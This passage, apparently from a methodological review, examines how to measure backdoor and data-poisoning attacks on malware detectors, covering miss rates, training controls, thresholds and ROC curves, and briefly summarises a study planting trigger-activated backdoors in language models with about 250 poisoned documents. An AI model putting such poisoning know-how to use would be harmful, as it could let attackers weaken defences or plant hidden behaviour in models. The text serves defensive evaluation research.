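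Poisoning sometimes made the Combined trigger less effective. The clearest case is a four-feature trigger placed in 150 benign files chosen for their similarity to particular malware. The clean network missed 56% of the triggered malware, and the poisoned one missed 15%. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, this attack would have a strength of 41 points, even though the attacker would have evaded detection more often without poisoning the training data.

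The cause of this fall is unclear. The attacker may have picked the trigger by studying the clean network, and the trigger may work less well on the slightly different network that retraining produces. If so, some of the fall would have occurred without any poison, and retraining a clean model from scratch would show how much.

The results on Android apps give a real version of the backdoor and the evasive trigger, side by side. Both triggers had 32 features, and the attacker put each into 1,000 benign apps:

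| Trigger | Clean network misses | Poisoned network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' own | 0.05% | 99.93% |
| Combined | 98.87% | 99.50% |

A paper that printed only the right-hand column would make these look like equally good backdoors.

The floor also depends on the detector and on what the attacker can change, so the type of trigger alone doesn't determine it. The clean EMBER network caught all malware with the Independent trigger of common values, but the clean Android network missed 89% of malware with a 32-feature trigger made by the same method. When Tian and colleagues limited the attacker to certain Android features and had it work from different data, the previously evasive triggers lost most of their evasiveness.

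### Where subtraction misleads

The trigger-specific effect can also look small when the clean network already misses most of the triggered malware. With the Combined trigger on Android, the clean network missed 98.87%, so poisoning could add at most 1.13 points to the miss rate. It added only 0.6 points, but that cut the detection rate from 1.13% to 0.50%, a loss of more than half of the remaining detections.

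General damage also limits how large the effect can be. Suppose a clean model misses 4% of plain malware and 5% of triggered malware, while the poisoned model misses 58% and 100%. The attacker has caused general damage and planted a very reliable backdoor, but the effect is only 41 points because the poisoned model already misses so much plain malware. A small effect is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor when the clean model misses much of the triggered malware or the poisoned model misses much of the plain malware.

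One alternative is to compare odds. The odds of a miss are the misses divided by the catches, so a miss rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The effect then becomes a ratio:

(odds of d ÷ odds of c) ÷ (odds of b ÷ odds of a)

A value of 1 means that the trigger multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor in both models. For the three invented detectors, the value is 28.5 with the backdoor, 0.86 with general damage and 1.13 with the evasive trigger. The backdoor's effect is clearly the largest on either scale. The effect of general damage is slightly positive in percentage points and slightly negative in odds, so its sign is not informative.

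Changes near the ceiling are easier to see in odds than in percentage points. In *PBP*, poisoning raised the miss rate from as much as 90% to about 99%. That is a gain of only 9 points, but it multiplies the odds of a miss by 11, from 9 to 99. The same multiplication would raise a starting miss rate of 5% to about 37%, a gain of 32 points.

The two scales can also disagree about whether there is an effect at all. Take these rates:

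| | Plain malware | Triggered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 4% | 20% |
| Poisoned model | 40% | 80% |

In percentage points, the effect is (80 − 40) − (20 − 4) = 24, which looks like a moderate backdoor. On the odds scale, there is no effect, because the trigger multiplies the odds of a miss by 6 in both models. This could happen if the poison moved all malware closer to the threshold and the trigger then lowered each file's score by about as much as it does in the clean model. More files would cross the threshold, but the poisoned model need not have learned anything about the trigger.

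An operator who wants to know how much extra malware gets through should use percentage points, because they reflect the number of files. Odds are probably better for judging whether training made the trigger itself more powerful, but they become unstable when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and rests on a handful of files. If results on the two scales differ as much as they do here, neither number answers the question, and the next step is a different experiment, such as testing a trigger that the poison never contained. Publishing the four rates lets readers calculate both measures.

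### Verdicts on the same files

The four averages also don't show which files each model missed. In the evasive-trigger case, the clean model misses 57% of triggered malware and the poisoned model misses 60%. The poisoned model could be missing the same files as the clean model, plus another 3% of the test set. But the averages would be the same if both models missed as little as 17% of the test set in common. The poisoned model would then miss 43% that the clean model catches, and catch 40% that the clean model misses.

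The files that show a backdoor most directly are those that only the poisoned model misses, and only when they carry the trigger. The four averages put limits on how many there can be:

| | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 47% | 60% |
| General damage | 0% | 42% |
| Evasive trigger | 0% | 43% |

For the backdoored detector, the other three rates add up to 13%, so they can account for at most 13 of the 60 points. Even without per-file data, this shows that at least 47% of the files must follow the backdoor pattern. For the other two detectors, the limits are too wide to be useful. The high figures are unlikely because they would require the poison or the trigger to reverse the verdict on many files in both directions, but the averages don't exclude them.

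Per-file verdicts would replace these ranges with a count. They would also show how files offset one another in the trigger-specific effect, which is an average of per-file values from −2 to 2 rather than a share of files. A file that passes only when the model is poisoned and the trigger is present contributes 1. A file contributes −1 if the clean model catches it with or without the trigger but the poisoned model catches it only with the trigger. An effect of zero could therefore mean that every file contributed zero or that many positive and negative values cancelled out.

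Some of this movement is normal. Two clean networks trained with different random seeds will disagree about some files, so the attack doesn't account for every file that follows the backdoor pattern. The count needs to be compared with counts from retrained clean models. Using each file as its own control also helps. Dey and Islam do this with images when they compare two auditing methods on the same set of 50,000. They resample the images but keep each image's two scores together, so images that are hard for both methods don't obscure the difference between the methods.

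### Which malware studies give all four rates?

Four of the malware studies discussed so far each omit at least one of the four rates. Where a study reports only overall accuracy, the table shows the highest possible miss rate, calculated by assuming that every error was missed malware.

| Study | Clean, plain | Clean, triggered | Poisoned, plain | Poisoned, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, EMBER | 0.9% | Printed | At most 1.4% | Printed |
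| Severi and colleagues, EMBER | 1.1% to 1.7% | Missing | Can be calculated | Printed |
| Xin and colleagues | At most 2.6% | Missing | At most 3.2% | Printed |
| Utomo and colleagues, EMBER 2018 | Missing | Used but not printed | At most 4.8% | Printed after filtering |

General accuracy loss can't explain a high attack success rate in any of these studies, because the poisoned models still catch nearly all malware without the trigger. The missing result is nearly always the clean model's performance on triggered malware, so it is unclear how often the triggers would evade detection without poisoning.

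Tian and colleagues found a floor of 0% for Independent triggers on a network similar to EmberNN, which supports the earlier inference that such a trigger is unlikely to hide malware from a clean EmberNN. For Combined triggers, the floor on the similar network was 81%. Severi and colleagues' poisoned EmberNN missed 88% to 89% of malware with a 16-feature Combined trigger at every poison level. If EmberNN had the same floor, the poison contributed only seven or eight percentage points.

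The poison probably did cause most of the LightGBM misses. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a little poison doesn't make a trigger weaker than it would be with no poison. Tian and colleagues' experiments show that it can, but on EMBER they saw this only with Combined triggers, and the LightGBM results in question used Independent ones.

Xin and colleagues tested several triggers on raw-byte networks, and their results show why the missing clean-model rate matters. When poison made up 1% of the data, 9.6% of malware with a random trigger evaded MalConvGCG, the later MalConv that reads whole files. With a trigger from an earlier attack called PBA, 64.6% did. PBA's trigger comes from a search for bytes that fool detectors in general, so a clean network might miss much of that malware too. Doubling the poison raised the PBA figure only to 66.3%, as one would expect if the trigger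 bytes, rather than the poisoning, caused most of the evasion.

But the same trigger reached 99.8% at the same poisoning rate when Xin and colleagues prepared the benign carrier files differently. If the trigger was unchanged, the extra 35 points must come from training, however much triggered malware a clean model would miss. That clean-model rate hardly matters for another trigger, MalPDT. The poisoned MalConvGCG missed only 1.7% of malware carrying MalPDT in the ordinary attack, but 82.0% with one version of the new method. The trigger evidently does not evade detection by itself, unless the weaker poison happened to cancel its effect. Comparisons like these are a fair substitute for the missing clean-model rate, but they give only a minimum for the poison's effect.

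Utomo and colleagues count a success only if the clean model detects the triggered file, so they must have known how much triggered malware the clean model missed. Their filter keeps evasive triggers from inflating the success rate, but it also hides how evasive each trigger was. On EMBER 2018, their Combined trigger had a success rate of 46.9% when randomly chosen benign files carried it and 86.9% when the carriers resembled malware. The 40-point difference shows that training mattered a great deal, but not how much malware with that trigger would have got past the detector before poisoning.

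## Which training controls show that the trigger caused the misses?

The four miss rates compare a poisoned model with a clean one, but the poisoned model may also have trained on more files, for longer, or on a different mix of malicious and benign software. Any of these differences could change what it misses. Each training control varies one factor to test a different alternative to the claim that the detector learned the trigger.

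| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The old model, from before the update | The detector already missed this malware |
| An update of equal size on clean data | Any retraining would have changed the misses |
| The poisoned files without the trigger | The files or their labels caused the misses, and the trigger was irrelevant |
| Random content in place of optimised content | Any extra bytes in the poisoned files would have worked as well |
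| A different trigger at test time | The detector passes any malware with an unfamiliar pattern |
| Rising amounts of poison | The misses don't depend on the poison |

### The old model and the clean update

In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues compared poisoned detectors with both the original model and a clean update. They attacked two raw-byte networks, MalConv and AvastNet. They first trained each network on 250,000 benign and 250,000 malicious files from 2015 to 2017. To imitate a vendor's update, they then continued training on about 32,000 benign and 32,000 malicious files from 2018.

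The dirty-label attack consists of adding a trigger of random bytes to malware and labelling it benign. A real attacker would need control of the labels to do this, for example as an employee of the vendor. The best attacks used a poisoning rate of 30%. The table shows the results, with plain miss rates calculated from the published detection rates. "Conservative" and "progressive" are two rules for when to stop training.

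| Network | Model | Plain malware missed | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvastNet | Old model | 16% | Unclear |
| AvastNet | Clean update | 2% | Unclear |
| AvastNet | Conservative attack | 15% | 82% |
| AvastNet | Progressive attack | 24% | 90% |
| MalConv | Old model | 7% | Unclear |
| MalConv | Clean update | 4% | Unclear |
| MalConv | Conservative attack | 6% | 79% |
| MalConv | Progressive attack | 21% | 91% |

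For AvastNet, the old model is a misleading baseline because it was out of date. It missed 16% of plain malware, and an update without poison cut that to 2%. After the conservative attack, the network missed 15%, so the poison did general damage of 13 percentage points that a comparison with the old model hides. D'Onghia and colleagues write that this attack let the detection rate rise by 1%, which is true only in comparison with the old model. They also put the loss of accuracy from the progressive attack at 4.4%, but compared with the clean update it was about 11 points.

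The choice of baseline matters less for the trigger-specific effect. If the trigger does nothing by itself, the effect of the conservative attack on AvastNet is 82 − 15 = 67 points with either baseline. The difference between the two models' misses on triggered malware, by contrast, would be 66 points with the old model and 80 with the clean update. Only a test on the old model can show whether the attacker could have used the trigger without waiting for an update.

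A clean update should also match the poisoned one in size and training time. Suppose an attacker adds poison to 64,000 evenly split files until it makes up 30% of the total. Every added file is labeled "benign", so the benign share rises from 50% to 65%. A detector trained on that mix may call more files benign whatever they contain, so a fair clean update would add the same number of ordinary benign files. D'Onghia and colleagues don't say whether their poison replaced ordinary files or was added to them, or how long the clean update ran.

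### When to stop training

The length of training had a large effect in these experiments. In the progressive attack, training continued until the network stopped improving on the poisoned malware. In the conservative attack, it stopped when the network began to miss more plain malware than the old model did.

The progressive attack on MalConv had a higher success rate than the conservative attack, 91% against 79%. But the network also missed 21% of malware without the trigger after the progressive attack, against 6% after the conservative one. The gap between misses with and without the trigger is 70 points for the progressive attack and 73 for the conservative one, so the conservative attack was slightly more specific to the trigger. Longer training apparently made the network miss more malware in general without making the trigger more powerful.

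The trigger multiplied the odds of a miss by about 59 after the conservative attack and 38 after the progressive one, which also suggests that the conservative attack was more specific. But the three-point difference is small, the published figures are rounded, and the best triggers had different lengths (150 bytes for the conservative attack and 175 for the progressive one). The conservative network also flagged 6% of benign files, against 4% for the progressive one, and a stricter detector would miss less malware without the trigger even if the attack were no more specific. On AvastNet the gaps are 66 and 67 points, so the two attacks were about equally specific there.

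### Did the control tests use triggered malware?

D'Onghia and colleagues report an "evasion rate" of 16% for the old AvastNet model and 1% for its clean update. For MalConv, the rates are 6% and 4%. The researchers write that these models detected the rest of "the same samples", which could mean the 4,000 test files either with the trigger or without it.

The control models' evasion rates seem more likely to come from plain files than from triggered ones. Each control model has a single evasion rate, printed beside the results for three different triggers, and a test on triggered files should have produced three. If the files were plain, these are ordinary miss rates, and the results lack a baseline for how often a clean model misses triggered files. If the files were triggered, the trigger made almost no difference to the control models, because every evasion rate is within about a percentage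 point of the miss rate on plain files.

They also tried a clean-label attack with triggers of 175 and 2,000 random bytes. The plots of its results appear to start at zero poison, where the updated networks missed only 2% to 3% of triggered malware, about the same as a clean update misses without a trigger. Random bytes of this kind don't seem to hide malware by themselves, so the trigger alone is unlikely to explain success rates of 79% to 91%.

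The floor matters more when the gap is small. In *TriggerOne* (2022), Di Cesare retrained a published MalConv on benign files, correctly labelled malware, and triggered malware labelled benign. The attacker here supplies a finished model instead of poisoning somebody else's data, but the measurement problem is the same. Di Cesare added the share of triggered malware that the model missed to the share of plain malware that it detected, and treated a total above 1 as proof of a backdoor. The total is above 1 exactly when the model misses a larger share of malware with the trigger than without it.

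An early attempt passed this test with a total of 1.06, but its model missed 45.7% of triggered malware and 39.4% of plain malware, a gap of only six points. The old model, which had no backdoor, missed 32% of plain malware and 36% or 37% of malware carrying triggers designed to evade it. Such triggers can therefore cause a gap of about four points on their own. The early attempt used an arbitrary trigger, which may well have a smaller effect, but a six-point gap is too small to interpret without knowing the gap that trigger causes in a model with no backdoor.

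Di Cesare's final attempt left no such doubt, because the model missed 97.4% of triggered malware but only 5.9% of plain malware. However, the attempt did not include a clean update for comparison. Detection of plain malware rose from 68% to 94%, which Di Cesare notes would help an attacker pass the model off as an improvement. But retraining on malware from the same collections would probably have improved any model, so the attack may still have reduced detection relative to a clean update. The false-positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 7.3%, so some of the apparent improvement may come from flagging more files of every kind.

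### Rising amounts of poison

More poison should usually strengthen a backdoor, but it should also increase general damage, so the series has to include plain malware.

In the clean-label experiments by D'Onghia and colleagues, the miss rate for triggered malware didn't rise steadily with the poisoning rate. With the 2,000-byte trigger, AvastNet missed 39.4% of triggered malware at a poisoning rate of 5%, and between 12% and 34% at higher poisoning rates. With the 175-byte trigger, its miss rate fluctuated between 5% and 32%, and was highest at a poisoning rate of 30%. MalConv never missed more than 8.5%, and D'Onghia and colleagues considered the attack on it a failure.

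AvastNet probably did learn something about the trigger, since it missed only 2% to 3% of triggered malware when trained without poison. But the erratic results are hard to explain, because misses should have grown with the number of extra benign files whether those files made the network more lenient or gradually taught it the trigger. Perhaps each result depended heavily on the particular training run. D'Onghia and colleagues don't report miss rates for malware without the trigger in these runs, so it is unclear whether those rates went up and down in the same way.

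Their strongest attack used a "latent" trigger, a pattern in MalConv's internal features that different bytes can produce in different files. The labels were again correct. With full knowledge of the network, the attacker got all 4,000 triggered malware files past it at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Without poison, the success rate seems to have been about 10%, compared with MalConv's usual miss rate of 4%, so the trigger may hide a little malware by itself. Attacks at higher poisoning rates also succeeded 100% of the time, so only the jump from zero to 0.1% shows an effect of poison. The attack was slightly weaker when the old detector already recognised the poisoned files as benign, probably because the network had less to correct.

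Attackers with less knowledge did much worse. One who knew the network's design, but not its weights or training data, reached 32% with 9% poison. One who also had a fifth of the training data reached 38% with 3% poison.

General damage could explain part of these two results. D'Onghia and colleagues equate 3% and 9% with 15,000 and 45,000 files, which are shares of the 500,000 original training files rather than of the 64,000 in the update. If 45,000 extra benign files went into the update, they more than doubled the benign files in it, and the network may have become more likely to classify any malware as benign. The plain miss rates would show whether it did, but D'Onghia and colleagues don't report them for any of the latent attacks. The omission hardly matters for the 0.1% attack, because they count only 32 poisoned files, and so few correctly labelled files are unlikely to do much general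 damage.

A poisoning attack's success may also depend on the number of poisoned files rather than their percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found this in language models. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Malware detectors may behave differently, but nobody can check unless papers report the number of poisoned files as well as the percentage.

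### Poisoned files without the trigger

This control keeps the files and labels the same and leaves out only the trigger pattern. For a clean-label attack, the files are then correctly labelled benign files. A detector trained on them should miss about as much triggered malware as a clean model does. If it misses much more, the choice of files caused the extra misses.

Removing the trigger from a dirty-label attack leaves plain malware labelled benign. Dolejš and colleagues used poison like this to raise the miss rate on plain malware. A model trained this way is hard to compare with a backdoored one, because the trigger can limit the general damage. When the falsely labelled malware carries a trigger, the network can learn the trigger as an exception and keep detecting everything else. Without the trigger, no consistent feature separates the falsely labelled malware from the rest, so the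 network may miss more plain malware than it would after the real attack. It is more useful to test both models on triggered malware, which shows how much of it gets through because of the false labels alone.

None of these malware studies trained a model on such files. Di Cesare did something related, pairing each triggered malware file, labelled benign, with a plain copy labelled malicious. Souly and colleagues used a similar balance when they fine-tuned a language model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each triggered request with a compliant answer, they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. Training data like this makes the trigger the best predictor of the assigned label, so the backdoor becomes more precise. It doesn't show how training on the same files without the trigger would have affected the model.

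### Random content in place of optimised content

Xin and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of which part of the poison matters. In their method, RAMP, the attacker modifies benign files until the detector gives them a high malware score, and then adds the trigger. The files remain harmless and keep their correct labels. The trigger is then the most reliable sign that these malicious-looking files are benign, so the detector is more likely to learn it.

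Xin and colleagues used 40,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, with 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. A poisoning rate of 1% therefore meant 320 training files. They fine-tuned published versions of MalConv and MalConvGCG. For comparison, they ran a trigger-only attack, which adds a random 96-byte trigger to benign files without modifying them first. The table shows the share of triggered malware missed, averaged over five random seeds. The two versions of RAMP put the extra content in different parts of the file.

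| Network | Attack | 1% poison | 2% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Trigger only | 5.5% | 7.6% | 20.1% | 30.5% |
| MalConv | RAMP (padding) | 73.0% | 66.5% | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| MalConv | RAMP (shift) | 65.4% | 62.9% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| MalConvGCG | Trigger only | 9.6% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| MalConvGCG | RAMP (padding) | 13.7% | 12.1% | 22.5% | 45.6% |
| MalConvGCG | RAMP (shift) | 13.9% | 18.7% | 14.8% | 37.6% |

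RAMP's results on MalConv barely change with the amount of poison. With the Combined triggers, a similar pattern suggested that the trigger might fool the detector without any poisoning. The trigger-only attack makes that unlikely here. In both attacks the test malware carries only the trigger, and MalConv missed just 5.5% of it after training with 1% trigger-only poison. The other 60 to 67 points of RAMP's miss rate must come from differences in the training files. On MalConvGCG, RAMP's gain over the trigger-only attack at 1% poison is only about four points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

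General accuracy loss can't explain the MalConv results either. The clean model classified 98.83% of plain files correctly, and the poisoned models averaged at least 98.49%. (Xin and colleagues describe the largest drop as below 0.3 points, but their table shows one of 0.34.) At 1% poison, the model attacked with the padding version of RAMP classified 98.75% of plain files correctly, so it missed at most 2.5% of plain malware.

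Xin and colleagues don't say whether their clean model is the old model or a clean update. A clean update seems more likely, because the old MalConv that Di Cesare used was also trained on EMBER and caught only 76% of a sample from SOREL-20M, the public collection that supplied RAMP's malware.

RAMP adds up to 20,000 bytes to each poisoned file, so Xin and colleagues also tried adding random bytes without optimising them. On MalConv, this did not clearly improve on the trigger-only attack. Adding bytes therefore doesn't explain RAMP's success by itself; the bytes must be chosen to raise the malware score.

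In another version, Xin and colleagues started the optimisation from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes. The poisoned files had almost the same average malware score (0.856, against 0.855 with random bytes), but the attack failed at every poisoning rate and accuracy on plain files fell noticeably. They think the malware content shared by these files interfered with learning the trigger. The network may have learned to associate that content with benign software, which would be a form of general damage. To find out, they would have to report misses and false alarms separately.

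The failed version also makes it less likely that RAMP works because training on malicious-looking files with benign labels brings all malware so close to the threshold that almost any change to a file would get it through. The files with malware content had equally high scores and the same labels, but triggered malware still didn't get through. In practice, such files wouldn't keep their benign labels, because at least five antivirus engines flagged 97% of a sample of 100, compared with 1% for the normal version.

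The comparison with the trigger-only attack may still exaggerate the effect of RAMP's modifications. RAMP uses the most malicious-looking files first, and Xin and colleagues don't say how the trigger-only attack chose its files. The choice of files alone made a 40-point difference for one trigger that Utomo and colleagues tested. They kept the trigger's features fixed, changed its values, and tested those values in both random and malware-like files, so the effect of the values can be separated from the effect of the choice of files.

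Apart from the clean-model floor, two controls are missing. Xin and colleagues didn't train on the modified files without the trigger, which would be the most direct test of whether those files make the detector more likely to label files benign. They also didn't test the poisoned detectors with a different trigger.

### A different trigger at test time

Ordinary programs rarely have 96 random bytes where RAMP puts its trigger, so MalConv could have learned to treat either those exact bytes or any unusual bytes there as a sign of harmless software.

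A tester can check how precisely the detector learned the trigger by adding a new random pattern of the same length in the same place. Suppose the poisoned detector misses 4% of plain malware and 80% of malware with the original trigger, while a clean model misses 5% with either pattern. If the poisoned detector misses about 5% with the new pattern, it has learned the trigger quite precisely. If it misses 75%, it has learned something much broader, which is still a backdoor but one that other malware authors could activate by accident. The clean model is necessary here too, because the new pattern might evade detection even without poisoning.

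Souly and colleagues use a test like this as one of their main metrics. They poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then measured how often it stayed in English after a different trigger that looked similar. They call this rate near-trigger accuracy, and the poison did not lower it, even though the real trigger worked almost every time.

If the new pattern does work, it may still be using the original backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that very different patterns can activate the same backdoor in an image classifier. They compared the network's average internal features for images with and without the trigger, and called the difference the backdoor direction. They then searched for other small changes to an image that moved its features in that direction. A standard search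 for changes that produce the attacker's chosen class had similar success without using this direction, and could end up in the same region.

A tester should therefore choose the new pattern in advance. If they search for one that works on the poisoned model, they may find the backdoor again, or an ordinary weakness that a clean model also has. The results of Abad and colleagues may not fully apply to malware, because an attacker can slightly change every pixel of an image but not every byte of a program.

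The latent trigger of D'Onghia and colleagues raises a similar problem in malware. Its bytes already differ from file to file, so changing only the bytes may leave the trigger intact. To test a different trigger, a tester would have to change which internal features the trigger activates, and would need access to the neural network to confirm the change.

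## How does poisoning move false negatives and the detection threshold?

Poisoning can make a detector miss more malware by lowering the malware's scores. It can also give more benign files high scores, so operators who recalibrate after an update may raise the threshold and miss more malware as a result. Only some of these increases in the miss rate go away when the operator recalibrates.

### Why compare detectors at 0.1% false positives?

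Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, estimate that a network has about 80 benign files for every malicious one. At that ratio, nearly half the alarms are false if a detector catches 97% of malware and flags 1% of benign files. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces that share to about 8%. Nguyen and colleagues say that the target for production systems is at most 0.1% and preferably 0.001% or less, and Joyce and colleagues agree that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

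Researchers usually calculate accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 on the model's estimated probability, which can produce far more false alarms than a limit of 0.1% of benign files allows. For example, the detector that Eljamal and Hendawi tested was over 98% accurate but flagged benign files at nearly twenty times that rate. To meet the limit, an operator would have to raise the threshold, which would increase misses by an unknown amount.

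The more accurate of two models can be worse at strict thresholds. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, Nguyen and colleagues found that a logistic regression (a simple linear model) was 94.15% accurate and boosted trees were 93.88% accurate. When they compared detection only at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less, the boosted trees scored 0.054 and the logistic regression scored zero, so it caught practically no malware at those rates.

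### A worked example

Suppose that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that benign files average 0 and malware averages 5. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a threshold t:

- false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − benign mean)
- miss rate = Φ(t − malware mean)

A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of Φ(−1.91), or 2.8%. With equal numbers of benign and malicious files, a file that scores 2.5 has a 0.5 probability of being malicious, and one that scores 3.09 has a 0.95 probability. At the 0.5 cutoff, the detector misclassifies about 0.6% of each class and is 99.4% accurate.

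The table shows what three kinds of poisoning damage would do. "Reset" means moving the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1% again.

| Effect of the poison | False positives, old threshold | Misses, old threshold | Reset threshold | Misses after reset | Accuracy at 0.5 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 2.8% | 3.09 | 2.8% | 99.4% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.02% | 7.9% | 2.59 | 2.8% | 98.8% |
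| Only malware scores fall by 0.5 | 0.10% | 7.9% | 3.09 | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| 0.3% of benign files get malware-like scores | 0.39% | 2.8% | 5.43 | 66.7% | 99.2% |

If all scores fall by 0.5, the detector misses nearly three times as much malware but also flags fewer benign files. The operator can restore both original rates by lowering the threshold to 2.59, because the shift doesn't change how well the detector separates malware from benign files.

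If only the malware scores fall, the miss rate at the old threshold is the same 7.9%. But the false-positive rate hasn't changed, so the threshold doesn't need to be reset to restore it, and the operator can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

In the last row, the poison makes a few benign files look like malware, as mislabeling benign training files as malware might. At the old threshold, the detector misses no more malware than before, but it raises about four times as many false alarms. To bring the false alarm rate back to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold above the average malware score, and the detector then misses two-thirds of all malware. Accuracy at the 0.5 cutoff falls by only about 0.15 percentage points.

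A strong backdoor moves scores much further. Suppose files without the trigger keep their original scores, but malware with the trigger averages 1 instead of 5. At the threshold of 3.09, the detector misses 98% of the triggered malware. Lowering the threshold to 2.59 still misses 94% and raises the false-positive rate to about 0.5%. To catch triggered malware as reliably as other malware, the operator would need a threshold of −0.91, which would flag 82% of benign files.

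### Reporting two thresholds

A test report should give the poisoned model's miss rates at the clean model's old threshold and at a threshold reset on clean validation data to the same target false-positive rate. It should also give the measured false-positive rate on the test files at each threshold. The results at the old threshold show what would happen if the operator installed the update without recalibrating. If the extra misses disappear after the reset, the poison mainly shifted the scores. If malware with the trigger still gets through after the reset but malware without it doesn't, general leniency toward all files can't explain the misses. Testers can run the four-cell comparison of clean and poisoned models at either threshold, but they should state which one they used.

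The validation files used to set the threshold must be separate from the test files. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had either chosen the threshold on the test set or not said how they chose it. Choosing it on the test set can change the reported detection rate by over 30% in relative terms. Even a threshold chosen on separate files can miss the target false positive rate. With boosted trees trained on SOREL-20M, they aimed for 0.09% to stay under 0.1%, but the rate on the test files was 0.149%.

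Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires many benign files. Nguyen and colleagues consider a result unreliable if the number of test files multiplied by the target rate is below 100, so testing at a rate of 0.1% requires at least 100,000 benign files.

A tester with fewer files can set a deliberately cautious threshold. *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, uses the Neyman–Pearson rule. It sorts the scores of n clean files and uses one of the highest as the threshold, chosen so that the true false-positive rate has only a small probability of exceeding the target. For a target of 0.1% and 95% confidence, n must be at least 2,995. Even the highest score is too low a threshold if all n scores fall in the lower 99.9% of the distribution, and the chance of that is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995.

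This caution means the classifier misses more malware. With exactly 2,995 files, the threshold is the highest benign score, and the false-positive rate averages about 0.03%. In the worked example, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 3.4, which raises the miss rate from 2.8% to 5.5% without any poisoning. A tester should therefore calibrate the clean and poisoned models by the same rule and on the same files, or a difference in calibration could be mistaken for damage from poisoning.

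The validation data also have to be free of poison. Suppose that 0.3% of the validation files labeled benign are actually malware, and that an undamaged model still gives them high scores. The threshold then rises to 5.43, by the same arithmetic as in the last row of the table, and the model misses two-thirds of malware even though it is undamaged.

### Comparing whole curves

Results at two thresholds give only two points on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, so a report should also include the full curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. If all scores fall by the same amount, the curve stays the same because each false-positive rate still goes with the same detection rate. If the gap between malware and benign scores shrinks, the curve drops.

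In the worked example, the detection rate at 0.1% false positives is Φ(d − 3.09), where d is the gap between the two averages. Reducing d from 5 to 4.5 cuts detection from 97.2% to 92.1%.

The area under the ROC curve, the usual one-number summary, falls only from 0.9998 to 0.9993. It is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, and it changes little because most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Plotting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, as Joyce and colleagues do, is better because it makes the region around 0.1% visible.

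The summary can also rank models differently from the error counts. When Eljamal and Hendawi compared their detector with AvastNet, AvastNet had a slightly larger area under the curve (99.68% against 99.61%), but at the chosen cutoffs it missed 46 more malicious files and flagged 67 more benign ones. Neither comparison shows which detector is better at 0.1%.

When a backdoor is suspected, plain and triggered malware should have separate ROC curves, both plotted against the same benign files. In the worked example, the curve for triggered malware has an area of 0.76 and a detection rate under 2% at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the curve for plain malware is unchanged by the attack.

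Two error rates are enough to estimate roughly how far apart the classes are, even without a curve. In the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, misses rose from 5.3% to 14.0% as false positives fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, they would be 3.47 standard deviations apart before the poisoning and 3.45 after it. Resetting the poisoned detector to its original false positive rate would then reduce misses to about 5.5%. Real scores seldom fit this model well, but the estimate suggests that the poison mostly made the detector less likely to flag files, and that better calibration could have undone most of the damage.

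### What random label flips should do

In theory, false labels should have this effect. Suppose an attacker flips a random share f of the malware labels to "benign", and the model learns the resulting probabilities perfectly. A file that used to get a probability p of being malicious now gets (1 − f)p. Every probability shrinks by the same factor, so the files stay in the same order and the ROC curve doesn't change.

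If the attacker flips a share f of the labels in both classes, a file's predicted probability of being malware changes from p to f + (1 − 2f)p. The files again keep the same order, and every verdict at a cutoff of 0.5 stays the same. But with 10% of labels flipped, no file can get a probability above 0.9. A detector with its threshold at 0.95 would then miss all malware, even though its accuracy at the 0.5 cutoff hadn't changed. Resetting the threshold to 0.86 would restore its original verdicts.

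Real models learn from limited data and can memorise individual false labels, which changes how they rank files by score. Attackers may also choose which labels to falsify, which can also change the ranking. If the ROC curve drops after label flipping, the cause is probably memorisation, selective flipping or something similar.

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a small quantum classifier for detecting network attacks raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks as more of the attacks in its training data were mislabeled as benign. A general fall in scores would produce the same pattern. With 5% or 10% of the 1,134 training attacks mislabeled, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set, but at 15% it missed 38.7% of the test attacks. A steady fall in scores could also explain this sudden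 jump, because a verdict changes only when a score crosses the cutoff. However, the paper attributes the jump to training, which ended at the same degraded solution in every run at 15%.

An older malware study shows how hard accuracy figures can be to interpret. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, trained eight kinds of model on a collection of 216,352 Windows files, then flipped 10% and 20% of the labels in both classes. They ran each condition once and did not fix the false-positive rate. These are some of the accuracies they report on test files:

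| Model | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
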